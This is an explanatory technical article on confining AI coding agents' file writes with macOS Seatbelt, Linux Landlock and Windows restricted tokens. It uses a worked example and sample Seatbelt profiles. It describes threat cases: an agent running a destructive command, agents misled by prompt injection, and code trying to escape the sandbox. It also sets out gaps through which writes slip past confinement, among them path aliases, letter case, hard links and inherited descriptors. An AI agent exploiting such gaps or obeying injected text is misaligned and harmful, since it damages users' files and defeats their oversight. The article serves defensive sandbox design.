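# Confining an AI agent's file writes with Seatbelt, Landlock and Windows restricted tokens

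## What it means to confine a process's writes

An AI coding agent uses a language model to do programming work on a person's computer. It reads and edits source files, runs tests and reports the results. It does much of this through shell commands, and a command that can edit one file can usually delete another. Several products therefore use the operating system to let the agent's commands change files only inside a chosen directory tree, the workspace. On macOS they use Seatbelt, a sandbox inside the kernel. On Linux they use Landlock, a security module with which a process restricts itself, or Bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own view of the disk. On Windows they use restricted tokens, cut-down versions of the record that holds a process's identity and rights. These mechanisms work very differently, but the products use them all for the same purpose, write confinement.

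### From model output to a running command

A language model only produces text. It can write a command, but another program has to run it, as OpenAI notes in describing one of its shell tools. That program is the agent harness, which also passes messages between the user and the model.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. One is a shell tool, whose parameters include a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that might name the shell tool and give the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness runs the command, appends its output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until a reply contains no tool call.

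A single request can set off hundreds of such calls, and asking the user about each one is tedious. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users of Codex once had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read, or let everything run.

Letting an agent run any command gives it broad access, because operating systems assign rights by user account. A process normally runs under the account of the process that started it. The user starts the harness and the harness starts the command, so the command can do whatever the user can do.

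In the example from here on, a developer named Ana starts an agent in `shop`, the directory of a web shop she is building. The example uses five places on her disk.

| Place | Contents | May the agent's commands change it? |
|---|---|---|
| `shop` | the project; this is the workspace | yes |
| `shop/.git` | the project's version history and Git's settings | no |
| `shop-old` | last year's version, in the directory next to `shop` | no |
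| a temporary directory | scratch files of compilers and test runners | yes |
| `Documents` | Ana's contracts, letters and tax returns | no |

Ana's account can write to all five. The last column is her wish, and so far nothing on the computer enforces it.

### Why the check belongs in the kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, the memory and the other hardware. An ordinary program cannot access the disk directly. To change a file, it has to make a system call, a request for the kernel to open, write, rename or delete something, and the kernel grants or refuses each request. It normally decides by file permissions. Every file has a record of its owner and of the accounts that may read or change it, and the kernel compares that record with the account of the requesting process. Ana's account may change the files in `Documents`, so the kernel grants the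 request whether it comes from her word processor or from a command that a model proposed.

In the sandboxes discussed here, the operating system attaches a restriction to the process, and the process's requests to change files must then pass both the ordinary permissions and the restriction. The restriction can only take rights away. Child processes inherit it, and in a sound design neither parent nor child can remove it.

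Inheritance matters because an agent's command rarely runs as a single process. When Ana's agent runs the project's tests, the shell starts a test runner, the runner starts a compiler, and the compiler may start helpers of its own. OpenAI's *Sandbox* page in the Codex documentation lists Git, package managers and test runners among the tools that inherit the boundary. Inheritance covers all these processes only if the limit is in place before any program interprets the model's text. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes a research harness that starts a child process to set this limit. The child gives up the ability to gain privileges, installs a Landlock ruleset that limits writing to one directory, moves into that directory, and only then starts a shell with the model's command.

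Telling the model where it may write affects only what the model is likely to output, so it can't replace confining the process. If a wrong variable makes Ana's test script clear the wrong directory, instructions to the model won't stop the script. Such instructions are still useful because they help the model avoid attempting actions that would fail. Codex includes them too, in a message that Bolin describes near the start of the prompt, which sets out the file permissions, the network access and the list of writable folders.

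The other measure is a filter on the command's text. *FailureMem* (2026), a framework for automated software repair, gives its agent a shell for reading code and tries to keep the shell read-only with such a filter. The harness rejects a command before it runs if it uses a listed name (`rm`, `mv`, `cp`, `touch` and others), redirects output or embeds another command. This blocks some harmless commands, such as those that redirect error messages, and it can't check what a permitted program does once it is running. For example, the command that starts Ana's tests may be two words long and name no file, even though the tests create several hundred.

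The text of a command reveals little about which programs it will run, as the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, illustrates. Users can list commands that should run outside the sandbox, and Claude Code compares the list with the text of each call. An entry for the container tool `docker` does not match a script that calls `docker`, or a call to `docker` by its full path. These misses are safe because the command stays in the sandbox. If a rule used the same comparison to forbid a program, a miss would let the program run. The kernel avoids this problem because it receives the request to change a file, whichever program makes it and whatever the command line looked like.

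Command filters are still useful alongside a kernel check. The harness in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* also uses pattern matching to reject recursive deletion, because a kernel check would allow a command that empties the workspace without leaving the permitted directory. Filters are weak as the only defence, yet some products have nothing else. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found in July 2026 that Codex and Gemini CLI had operating-system sandboxes for macOS, Linux and Windows, that Claude Code had one that users must switch on, and that OpenCode relied on permission rules and command parsing.

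### The property, stated exactly

Write confinement holds for a command if, for every process in the tree that the command starts and for every write that such a process makes, the changed object lies in a writable root and not in a protected path. A writable root is a directory whose contents the policy allows the process to change. A protected path is a file or directory inside a writable root that must stay read-only. In symbols, let T be the command's process and all its descendants, R everything inside the writable roots, and P everything at or below a protected path. Then

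for all p ∈ T and all writes w by p: object(w) ∈ R and object(w) ∉ P.

For Ana, R is the contents of `shop` and of the temporary directory, and P is `shop/.git` and everything in it. `shop-old` and `Documents` are in neither set, so they are read-only.

The sentence covers *every process in the tree*, including one that keeps running in the background after the command has ended. It does not cover processes outside the tree, and the harness is usually outside. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code reaches a user's files in two ways: through built-in tools for reading and editing, which run inside the Claude Code process, and through shell commands and their child processes. Anthropic's sandbox covers only the shell commands; permission rules govern the built-in file tools. Codex's sandbox similarly covers its own shell tool. According to Bolin, tools that come from MCP servers,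 which are separate programs that give the model further abilities, have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox on shell commands therefore supports the claim that the agent's shell commands cannot write outside `shop`, but not the broader claim that the agent cannot.

*Every write* covers more than putting new bytes into a file. OpenAI's *Permissions*, the reference for Codex's newer policy format, counts creating, renaming and deleting as part of write access, and the full list of operations is longer. The *changed object* in the definition is the file that actually changes, not the name in the request. Checking only the name can allow writes outside the permitted directory. The path of `shop-old` begins with the same characters as the path of `shop`, so a check that compares only leading characters would allow writes to `shop-old` when only `shop` is permitted. Links can also make a name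 in one directory lead to a file in another.

R and P also have to come from somewhere the model does not control. If the confined party can choose the boundary, the user gains no protection, even if the kernel enforces it perfectly. Codex once got this wrong. According to an entry in GitLab's advisory database, Codex has since version 0.39.0 based the boundary on where the user started the session, rather than on a value the model generated.

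Two sets are enough for Ana's policy but not for every policy. In the format that OpenAI's *Permissions* describes, a more specific entry overrides a broader one, so a user can forbid writes to `Documents` but allow them in one folder inside it. Under such a policy, the most specific entry covering the changed object must grant writing, and a prohibition wins if two entries are equally specific.

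The definition doesn't require a sandbox to allow any writes, so a sandbox that refused every write would satisfy it and be useless. Wiesen notes that too tight a limit leads back to constant requests for approval.

### What lies outside the definition

Confining a process's writes does not restrict what it can read. A confined command may still open every file in `Documents`. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user lists those files as off-limits.

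Confining writes also doesn't restrict network access. Products often ship the two limits together, but they are separate mechanisms, and Claude Code has a setting that removes the limits on files while keeping those on network destinations. The limits can still depend on each other, as Anthropic's warning about that setting shows. A command that is allowed to write anywhere can change startup files or the agent's own settings, and so widen what later commands may do.

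Permission rules and approval prompts, not write confinement, determine which commands may start. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this separation in Codex, where the sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do and the approval policy determines when the harness must stop and request approval. A confined process may start any program, but that program can write only to permitted locations.

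### Whom the sandbox is meant to hold

How useful a write limit is depends on what causes the process to attempt forbidden writes. There are three cases to consider separately, though they overlap in practice.

An agent issues a *mistaken command* without meaning harm. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for the operational safety of coding agents, includes a scenario in which an agent has two plausible tools. One moves some files and logs the change, and the other frees space by deleting the root of a shared cache. An agent that picks the wrong tool does real damage. If the cache lies outside the writable roots, a working sandbox blocks the deletion and the agent gets an error message.

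A *program misled by hostile text* does what an attacker wants. With coding agents, this usually happens through prompt injection, where a web page, an issue report or a comment in a source file contains instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns of this in connection with network access and web search. The resulting commands may target a particular file, and may be ones that no well-meaning agent would produce. They still go through ordinary system calls, which the kernel allows or denies regardless of where the command came from.

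Some code is designed to escape the sandbox. It may be a malicious package that the agent installed, or a program that the agent ran because of an injected instruction. It looks for a flaw in the kernel, a gap in the policy, or a process outside the sandboxed process tree that will write files for it.

Process sandboxes are commonly meant to contain mistaken commands and misled programs. Their role against code that tries to escape is less settled. Wiesen's account of the Windows design comes closest to defining that role. An early version tried to block network access by setting environment variables that well-behaved programs consult. Wiesen calls this protection only advisory, because a hostile program could ignore the variables, and so would many innocent programs that did their own networking. OpenAI replaced it with firewall rules. A limit that any program can ignore does not contain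 even honest mistakes, so an enforced limit has to resist some hostile code.

But it is easier to resist code that makes forbidden requests than code that attacks the kernel, which every process on the machine shares. Wiesen describes Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine with its own copy of Windows, as much stronger isolation, but he rejected it because the agent has to work on the user's actual files and tools. Containers isolate a group of processes more broadly, but OpenAI says its own container setup does not prevent every attack, and advises using it without the inner sandbox only for repositories that the user trusts. This suggests that a process sandbox can be expected to stop any program, even a malicious one, that tries to write to `Documents` by ordinary means, but that someone who expects to run malware designed to escape should put a stronger boundary around the sandbox.

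### A real policy of this shape

Codex's default for local work, which OpenAI calls workspace-write, closely matches Ana's table. Commands can read files almost anywhere, and they can write in the directory where the user started Codex and in temporary directories such as `/tmp`. They have no network access. Inside each writable root, `.git` stays read-only, as do `.agents` and `.codex` if they exist, because the contents of these directories can affect programs that later run with more rights.

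For a folder without version control, Codex recommends read-only mode instead, and it may also start in that mode until the user declares the folder trusted. These details come from the documentation as of mid-2026. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a practitioner's article of 31 August, reports that one approval policy and an old shortcut flag have since been removed, but it still lists workspace-write as the default. OpenAI's published managed configuration for its internal use of Codex permits only the read-only and workspace-write modes.

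Under this default, an agent that Ana starts in `shop` can edit her code and fill the temporary directory. It can read `shop-old` and `Documents` but not change them. If a command needs to write elsewhere, Codex asks her first. Any command she allows to run outside the sandbox runs with all her rights.

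## Which operations change a file, and which file they change

To enforce Ana's policy, the kernel has to recognise every request that changes a file and identify the file. A program can destroy a file without writing to it, and one file can have several paths.

### Contents, names and attributes

Linux and macOS store a file separately from its name. The file is an object on the disk, called an inode, which holds attributes such as the owner, permissions and timestamps, and points to the contents. The name is an entry in a directory, which is a list of names and the objects they refer to. NTFS, the usual filesystem on Windows, makes a similar separation. A write policy therefore has to cover changes to contents, directories and attributes.

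Programs change a file's contents by overwriting bytes, appending bytes to the end or truncating the file. On Linux, a program selects append mode by setting a flag when it opens the file, as the manual page *open(2)* explains. The program can usually clear that flag later and overwrite the existing contents, so a policy gains little by allowing appending but forbidding overwriting.

Truncation cuts a file to a given length, often zero. *Landlock*, the kernel's guide to that module (Salaün, 2026), lists several ways to do it. A program can empty a file while opening it only for reading. The system call `creat` creates a file or, if one with that name exists, empties it. A policy limited to requests to open files for writing would not cover the read-only case, and Landlock has a separate right for truncation.

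Creating a file adds the file itself and a directory entry for it. Deleting a file removes only the entry, and the kernel frees the contents once the file has no entries left and no process has it open. Under ordinary Unix permissions, deletion requires write permission on the directory, not the file, so Ana can delete a file that she isn't allowed to edit. A sandbox that only stopped programs from opening her contracts for writing would still let `rm` delete them.

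According to *rename(2)*, renaming can move a file to another directory, and if the new name already exists there, the moved file replaces the old one in a single step. If a command moved a draft from `shop` to `Documents/contract.pdf`, the existing contract would be lost even though no program had opened it. The policy has to cover both directories and any file the move replaces. Renaming a directory also changes the path of everything inside it.

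A hard link gives an existing file a second name. According to *link(2)*, both names have the same permissions and owner, and nobody can tell which was the original. Making a hard link also changes the file slightly, because it increases the count of names stored in the file object. If a sandboxed command could hard-link a letter from `Documents` into `shop`, the letter would gain a name under which the policy allows writing. Linking therefore needs a check on both the directory the file comes from and the one the new name goes into, and Landlock has a rule for this too.

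A symbolic link is a small file that contains a path. Creating one does not change the target, which need not exist. A sandbox can let a command create a link in `shop` that points to `Documents`, as long as it checks where later writes through the link end up. However, programs outside the sandbox can write to `Documents`, and they may follow the link too. The JavaScript package manager pnpm guards against this. According to its *Store & Lockfile Settings*, if the lockfile (a record of exact package versions) is a symbolic link, pnpm will not write through it unless the user has listed the target directory. pnpm ignores such a list in the project's own settings, because otherwise a repository could supply both the link and the permission to write through it.

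Programs can also create directories and special files. Data written to a named pipe or a socket goes to another process, which may act on it. A device file gives access to hardware, and writing to a disk's device file changes the data stored on the disk without going through any directory. On Linux, only privileged processes can create device files.

The remaining operations change attributes: permissions, owner, timestamps, and extended attributes, which are named values attached to a file. They can do harm without changing the file's contents. A command could remove Ana's right to read `Documents`, or give every account on the machine access to it. A wrong timestamp can make a build tool skip a file it should compile.

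Some attribute changes are only side effects of other operations. Reading a file may update its last-access time, and according to *INODE(7)*, creating or deleting a file updates its directory's modification time. If access-time updates counted as writes, a sandbox that let Ana's agent read `Documents` would fail to confine its writes. The definition of write confinement should therefore cover attribute changes that a process explicitly requests and exclude the access-time updates that the kernel makes when a file is read.

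### From a path to a file

Most of these operations identify their file by a path, which the kernel resolves to an object. *path_resolution(7)* describes how Linux does this. The lookup starts at the process's root directory if the path begins with `/`, and at the process's current working directory otherwise. The kernel looks up the first component there, moves into the directory it finds, looks up the next component, and so on. The component `..` leads to the parent directory. If a component is a symbolic link, the kernel first follows the path inside the link, up to a limit of 40 links for the whole path. If another filesystem is mounted on a directory, the lookup continues in that filesystem.

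When a path ends in a symbolic link, opening it for writing normally opens the link's target, but deleting or renaming it acts on the link itself.

Suppose Ana works on Linux and her project is `/home/ana/shop`. A policy check that compares only text must reject `/home/ana/shop-old/cart.js`, which belongs to last year's version, even though its path begins with the same characters. Comparing whole path components is enough to reject it, since `shop` and `shop-old` are different components. But that check would still accept `/home/ana/shop/../shop-old/cart.js`, which has `shop` in the right place and leads to the same file.

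Deleting each `..` together with the component before it works only if that component is an ordinary directory. If `shop/last-year` is a symbolic link to `shop-old/src`, then `shop/last-year/..` is `shop-old`, but the deletion gives `shop`. A program can also reach `shop-old` through the link without using `..`, because a write to `shop/last-year/cart.js` changes `shop-old/src/cart.js`.

On macOS, `/tmp` is a symbolic link to `/private/tmp`, so a compiler that writes to `/tmp/out.o` creates `/private/tmp/out.o`. If the check compares paths as text, a rule for one spelling does not match the other. The compiler gets an error, which someone notices, if the rule was meant to allow the write, but a missed rule that forbids writing leaves a protected file open to changes, perhaps for months. The Seatbelt profile of the build tool Bazel, reproduced on jmmv.dev, uses the long forms `/private/tmp`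 and `/private/var/tmp`.

Letter case causes the same problem. The standard filesystems of macOS and Windows normally ignore it, so `shop/.GIT/config` and `shop/.git/config` are the same file, and an agent can bypass a case-sensitive check that protects only the lower-case spelling by using the other one. On most Linux filesystems they are different files, so converting every path to lower case before comparing would wrongly treat them as one.

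Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows two spellings of some letters. The `é` in a folder called `café` can be a single character or an `e` followed by a combining accent. The two look identical on screen but consist of different bytes. APFS, Apple's current filesystem, treats them as the same name, while NTFS and most Linux filesystems treat them as different names and allow both folders in the same directory.

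Windows has other aliases too. A junction is a directory entry that redirects lookups to another directory, much as a symbolic link does. Ordinary projects can contain junctions because pnpm creates them when a user lacks the rights to make symbolic links, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Windows can also keep a shortened second name for old programs that expect at most eight characters and a three-character extension, so `Documents` may also be reachable as `DOCUME~1`.

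It makes sense for the launcher to resolve the writable roots to a standard form, because it does this once, before any untrusted code runs. If a harness also resolves each path that a running command requests and compares it with those roots, another process can replace a directory with a symbolic link between the comparison and the write. A Linux program can refuse to follow links when it opens a file, but the basic option for this checks only the last component of the path and still follows links in the earlier ones, according to *open(2)*. The kernel does the lookup itself, so it can find the object and check it in the same system call.

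### A file with names on both sides of the boundary

Resolving a path correctly is still not enough to confine a write when the file has hard links, and pnpm creates thousands of them. It keeps downloaded packages in a store, which on Linux is by default in the user's home directory, outside any project. Projects that use the same package share the store's copy. A one-megabyte package appears in both the project and the store but takes up only one megabyte on disk, because the names in both places refer to the same data.

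Suppose Ana installed the projects `shop` and `shop-old` with pnpm, and both use version 1.0.0 of a package called `foo`. In the layout that pnpm's *Symlinked `node_modules` structure* describes, `shop/node_modules/foo` is a symbolic link to a directory deeper inside `shop/node_modules`. The files in that directory are hard links to the store, so the package's `index.js` is one file with at least three names, one each in `shop`, `shop-old` and the store.

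While debugging, Ana's agent adds a print statement to `shop/node_modules/foo/index.js`. The sandbox allows the write because the symbolic link stays within `shop`, the resolved path is in a writable root, and no protected path is involved. The line now also appears in `shop-old`, which Ana's policy was supposed to keep unchanged. pnpm's *Node-Modules & Hoisting Settings* warns that with hard links, an edit in one project changes every project that links the same package.

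If a program saves a change by overwriting the file in place, all three names lead to the new text. Many editors instead write a new file and rename it over the old one. Then only the name in `shop` leads to the new text, because renaming doesn't change the other hard links. Deleting `shop/node_modules` doesn't affect `shop-old`, because it removes names and not the shared contents. Changing the file's permissions affects every project that links to it.

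Does this break the definition of write confinement, which depends on where the changed object lies? For a file with one name, that place is clear. For `index.js`, the definition could require that the name the agent used is permitted, or that every name of the file is. On the first reading the sandbox did its job, and Ana's old project changed anyway. The second reading is what she wants. Let W stand for the permitted places, that is, everything in R that is not in P, and let names(o) be the set of all names of an object o. The sharper condition is

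for all p ∈ T and all writes w by p: names(object(w)) ⊆ W.

A kernel can hardly check at each write whether a file also has a name outside the workspace, because on many filesystems the file object records how many names it has but not where they are. The kernel could refuse to change any file with more than one name, but this would also block writes to files whose names are all inside the workspace.

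A check on names can still provide the stronger property under three conditions. When the command starts, no file has one name inside W and another outside it. The sandbox permits a link or a rename only if the old and new names are both in W. It also never lets the command move a directory with a protected path below it. A newly created file then has its only name in W, links and renames add names only in W, and deletion adds none. The command therefore cannot produce a file with names both inside and outside W, so every write through a permitted name changes a file whose names are all permitted. The argument fails if a process outside the sandbox creates a link that gives a file names both inside and outside W while the command is running.

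So the definition holds only if the disk meets a condition that the sandbox doesn't establish, and somebody has to check it. On Linux and macOS, `find shop -type f -links +1` lists the files in `shop` that have more than one name, but not where the other names are.

Ana can fix this in pnpm's settings by having it copy or clone packages. A clone is a separate file that shares disk space with the original until one of the two changes, so an edit in `shop` affects only `shop`. pnpm already copies or clones packages that an install script or a patch will modify. For other packages, it defaults to trying cloning first on macOS and hard links first on Linux and Windows. According to pnpm's release notes, the Linux order is new in version 12. Version 11 tried cloning first, but ext4, a very common Linux filesystem, can't clone, so its users get hard links in both versions.

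The danger also depends on who runs the installation. If the agent installs the packages from inside a sandbox that allows writing only to the project, pnpm can't make hard links anywhere above the project. It then puts the store in `shop/node_modules/.pnpm-store`, so all names of every package file are inside the workspace. The danger arises in the ordinary case, where Ana ran the installation herself last week. Adding the shared store to the writable roots would make it worse, because pnpm's store is meant only for users and processes that trust one another.

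The same edit would fail under another pnpm layout, which keeps one central directory of packages for the whole machine and puts only symbolic links to it in each project. A write to `shop/node_modules/foo/index.js` then resolves to a path outside `shop`, and a sandbox that checks the resolved path blocks it.

### When the kernel checks permission

A program that wants to change a file's contents usually opens it first. The kernel follows the file's path, checks permission and returns a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. Windows returns a handle, which serves the same purpose. To write, the program then passes only the descriptor or handle and the data. According to Salaün, Linux checks permission to read or write when a process opens the file, and not again at each read or write. A program can also map an open file into its memory and change the file by changing that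 memory, without a write call.

The descriptor refers to the file rather than its path, so it still leads to the original file if another process renames it, deletes it or replaces it with another. The descriptor also keeps the access it was opened with. A program can create a file with read-only permissions and receive a descriptor that it can write to, because the permissions apply only to later attempts to open the file.

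A restriction that takes effect after a file was opened can therefore come too late. Suppose the agent harness has a log open for writing in Ana's home directory, outside `shop`. It starts a child process, restricts the child and has it run the model's command. By default, a descriptor on Linux stays open when a process starts a new program, so the command inherits a writable descriptor for the log. If the command writes to that descriptor, it changes a file outside the writable roots without having to open it by name. The launcher causes this violation of write confinement by leaving the descriptor open.

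The launcher must start the command with only the descriptors it needs. On Linux it can mark a descriptor as close-on-exec, so that the kernel closes it when the process starts another program. It should set the mark in the call that opens the file, because otherwise another thread may start a program before the mark is set. *open(2)* describes this race. Libraries inside the harness may open files without the mark, so it is safer for the child to close every descriptor it doesn't need just before it starts the shell. That includes descriptors opened only for reading, because a process running under the file owner's account can use one to change the file's permissions.

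Three descriptors normally remain, for input, output and error messages. If the harness connects the command's output directly to a file outside the workspace, the command can write to that file. A pipe avoids this because the command writes only into the pipe, and the harness reads from it and controls what is stored.

On Windows, a child process inherits a handle only if the launcher has marked the handle as inheritable and asks for inheritance when it creates the child. The launcher can also limit inheritance to an explicit list of handles. The default is safer than on Linux, but a launcher that needs inheritance for the command's output may pass on other inheritable handles if it omits the list.

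### The operations in one table

Each row gives an operation, its effect, and what a check must account for. "The file reached" means the object the lookup ends at after following any links.

| Operation | What it changes | What the check has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file | adds a file and a directory entry | the directory that receives the entry |
| Overwrite | contents | the file reached, and any other names it has |
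| Append | contents, at the end | the same as for overwriting |
| Truncate | length, and with it the contents | the file reached, even if the program opens it only for reading |
| Delete | removes a directory entry; the contents go with the last name and the last open descriptor | the directory that loses the entry |
| Rename or move | entries in one or two directories; may replace an existing file | both directories, the replaced file, and protected paths below a moved directory |
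| Make a hard link | adds a name to an existing file | the place of the existing name and the place of the new one |
| Make a symbolic link | adds a small file that contains a path | the directory that receives the link; later writes at the place they reach |
| Make a directory | adds a directory and an entry for it | the parent directory |
| Make a special file | adds a named pipe, socket or device file | the parent directory and the type of file |
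| Change permissions, ACL or owner | who may use the file | the file or directory reached, and any other names it has |
| Change timestamps | the recorded times | the same as for permissions |
| Change extended attributes | named values attached to the file | the same as for permissions |
| Write through an inherited descriptor or handle | contents of a file that is already open | what the launcher passes on, before the command starts |

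## Seatbelt: profiles checked by the macOS kernel

macOS can check all these operations with Seatbelt. A launcher lists the permitted operations in a profile. The kernel attaches the profile to a process and compares the process's requests with it. Apple restricts its own system services this way, and apps from the Mac App Store too. Coding agents reach Seatbelt through older interfaces that Apple has deprecated: they still ship with macOS, but Apple advises developers not to use them.

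### From the profile to the kernel's check

A harness can apply a profile with either `sandbox-exec` or `sandbox_init`. `sandbox-exec` is a command-line program that runs a given command under a given profile. `sandbox_init` is a C function that restricts the process that calls it. The unofficial *Apple Sandbox Guide v1.0* (reverse.put.as, 2011) describes `sandbox-exec` as a front end for `sandbox_init`.

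*Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), an account of the system's internals, explains that a process can sandbox only itself. If the harness called `sandbox_init` in its own process, it would restrict itself permanently. It therefore creates a child process, which applies the profile just before loading the command. *sandbox_macos.rs*, from a development branch of the code editor Zed, requires `sandbox_init` to be called at this point.

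When Ana's agent runs `npm test` through `sandbox-exec`, the following happens:

1. The harness starts `sandbox-exec` with the profile and the command.
2. A system library, libsandbox, interprets the profile, which is a small program in a dialect of the language Scheme. It compiles the result to bytecode, a list of simple instructions.
3. `sandbox-exec` passes the bytecode to the kernel, which does some basic validation and attaches it to the process.
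4. `sandbox-exec` replaces itself with `npm test`. The process is still the same one, so the profile stays attached.
5. The tests try to open a file for writing, and the kernel evaluates the bytecode before it carries out the request.

The last step relies on the kernel's Mandatory Access Control Framework, which Apple adapted from TrustedBSD, a project that added such controls to FreeBSD. The framework provides around 300 hooks, which are points where a security module can approve or refuse an operation. Most hooks correspond to system calls or filesystem operations, and they apply to every program. When the kernel calls a hook used by Seatbelt, which is one of these modules, Seatbelt translates the hook into an operation name from the profile language. It checks a general policy that covers all processes on the Mac, then the profile of the requesting process, and either can refuse the request.

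A refused system call normally fails with the error EPERM, "operation not permitted", and the kernel writes a message to the system log. The command can handle the error or stop.

Child processes inherit the profile, and no process can remove its own. However, a process outside the sandbox can issue a token that the sandboxed process can use to gain access to a particular file or directory. The token only works if the profile contains a rule for tokens of that kind, and a profile for an agent's commands can leave such rules out.

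The profile doesn't affect files that are already open, according to Chromium's sandbox documentation. The launcher therefore has to close unneeded file descriptors on macOS too.

### The profile language

Profiles are written in SBPL, the Sandbox Profile Language, and a write policy needs only a few of its elements. Apple has never documented the language for outside developers, so kerrnel and rsesek included a short description in a 2020 design document for Chromium.

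| Element | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(version 1)` | the version of the language |
| `(deny default)` or `(allow default)` | the decision when no other rule matches |
| `file-write*` | the family of operations that change files |
| `(literal "/dev/null")` | exactly this path |
| `(subpath "/Users/ana/shop")` | this path and everything below it |
| `(regex #"\.dylib$")` | every path that fits the pattern |
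| `(param "WORKSPACE")` | a value that the launcher supplies |

A rule consists of `allow` or `deny`, an operation and usually some filters. The operation `file-write*` covers a group of narrower operations, such as `file-write-unlink` for deleting. If a rule lists several filters, it applies when any of them matches. Wrapping the filters in `require-all` makes the rule apply only when all of them match, and `require-not` matches when the filter inside it does not.

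It is not entirely clear whether `subpath` always covers the named directory itself. According to kerrnel and rsesek, it does. But according to a comment in *zerobox-sandboxing 0.3.3*, a library for running commands in a sandbox, `subpath` alone leaves a gap when a program creates the named directory for the first time. The library therefore adds a `literal` filter for the same path whenever it protects a directory. The extra filter has no downside, so it makes sense to write both.

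Regular expressions need more care. The one in the table, from *Sandbox.cpp*, is not anchored to the start of the path, so the Swift compiler can use it to allow reading shared libraries anywhere on the disk. In a rule that allows writing, the unanchored pattern `/shop/` would also cover a folder called `shop` inside `Documents`. A pattern for a writable location should start with `^` and the full path.

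If a launcher pastes a directory name into the profile's text, an unescaped quotation mark in the name can end the string early and change the rules. Passing the name as a parameter avoids this because the interpreter receives it as a value.

When several rules match, the last one wins. The clearest source for this is a comment in the code of *harn-vm 0.8.57*, another program that generates profiles, which gives it as the reason for writing the `deny` for a read-only directory after every `allow` for writing. This is a third party's account of an undocumented language. Bazel's profile on jmmv.dev is consistent with it. One rule denies all writing and a later one allows writing in certain directories, so no build could write its output if the first match won. However, both profiles would also work if the more specific rule won. A developer can test this on a Mac by giving one path an `allow`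 and a `deny` with identical filters, then swapping their order.

### A profile for `shop`

Suppose the project is in `/Users/ana/shop`. This profile lets commands write there, in the shared temporary directory and to `/dev/null`, the device that discards whatever a program sends it:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write*
    (subpath (param "WORKSPACE"))
    (subpath "/private/tmp")
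    (literal "/dev/null"))
```

The harness saves it as `shop.sb`, outside the writable roots so that no command can rewrite the rules for the next one, and starts the tests:

```
/usr/bin/sandbox-exec -D WORKSPACE=/Users/ana/shop -f shop.sb npm test
```

Four requests show how the rules work together.

| The command writes to | Last rule that matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `/Users/ana/shop/cart.js` | `allow file-write*`, through the workspace filter | allowed |
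| `/Users/ana/shop-old/cart.js` | `deny file-write*` | EPERM |
| `/tmp/out.o` | `allow file-write*`, through `/private/tmp` | allowed |
| `/dev/null` | `allow file-write*`, through the `literal` filter | allowed |

The second request fails because `subpath` matches only a directory and the paths under it. The third succeeds because the profile includes `/private/tmp`, the directory that `/tmp` links to. *harn-vm 0.8.57* lists both `/tmp` and `/private/tmp`.

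The fourth request is easy to forget. Shell scripts constantly send unwanted output to `/dev/null`, which counts as writing to a file, so many would fail without the rule. Bazel's profile allows writing in all of `/dev`. Ordinary permissions still keep Ana's account from writing to the disk devices there, but with the `literal` filter, her profile blocks those writes whatever the permissions are.

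The profile is still too strict because it blocks writes to the per-user directory below `/private/var/folders` where most Mac programs put their scratch files. The harness should pass that directory as a second parameter. The profile is also too loose because it lets commands change `shop/.git`, and blocking those changes would need an exception to the write permission.

Hard-linked package files also remain a problem, because the rules match paths. No official list shows which operations `file-write*` includes, so only a test can show whether the profile stops a command from linking a letter from `Documents` into the workspace.

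### Allowing or denying by default

The profile above allows everything and then restricts file writes. The alternative starts with `(deny default)` and allows each operation that commands need. For Ana's tests, it would need rules that let them read files, start programs, create child processes and query system properties, in addition to the same `file-write*` rule.

The two approaches treat a write to `Documents` the same way, but they differ on operations the profile's author didn't anticipate. If a macOS release added a way to change files that `file-write*` didn't cover, a profile that allows by default would permit it, and one that denies by default would block it. Denying by default also blocks requests to system services that might write files on the command's behalf, unless the author allows them.

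Kerrnel and rsesek describe a choice between two risks: a tight profile may break the program by blocking something that Apple's libraries start to need after an update, and a loose one may leave an attacker something useful. Chromium accepted more breakage so that its developers would have a list of permitted resources they can audit for each new macOS version.

Chromium's developers know which programs they are confining. The security firm Trail of Bits recommends going through the categories of operation for a particular application, and writing separate profiles for subcommands that do very different things, such as building a site and serving it. A coding agent, by contrast, may run any compiler, test runner or script on the Mac, so a harness that denies by default needs a broad set of basic permissions. If the only aim is to confine writes, the shorter profile is easier to check and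 breaks fewer tools. A product that also restricts the network or system services should deny by default.

### How Codex, Claude Code and Bazel write their profiles

Codex runs commands through `sandbox-exec` and passes the profile as text with the `-p` option, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Its *codex-core* component expects the program at `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec`. According to a comment in *seatbelt.rs*, from a public fork of Codex, the path is fixed because an attacker might have placed a fake `sandbox-exec` in a directory that the shell searches first.

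*zerobox-sandboxing 0.3.3* has the same comment word for word, and its macOS code appears to be a later descendant of Codex's. It builds the profile from a fixed base policy followed by rules for reading, writing and the network. When the network is off, it usually adds no network rule at all, which only works if the base policy denies by default. It resolves symbolic links in each writable root and passes the result as a parameter. For Ana, the central rule would look roughly like this:

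```
(allow file-write*
    (require-all
        (subpath (param "WRITABLE_ROOT_0"))
        (require-not (literal (param "WRITABLE_ROOT_0_EXCLUDED_0")))
        (require-not (subpath (param "WRITABLE_ROOT_0_EXCLUDED_0"))))
    (subpath (param "WRITABLE_ROOT_1")))
```

`WRITABLE_ROOT_0` is `shop`, the excluded path is `shop/.git`, and `WRITABLE_ROOT_1` is the temporary directory. The exception is part of the `allow` rule, so it doesn't depend on the order of the rules.

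Much of this knowledge is secondhand. For example, to permit unrestricted writing, the code in the same file allows `file-write*` on every path that matches `^/`, which is "allegedly" more permissive, according to a comment, than the same rule without a filter.

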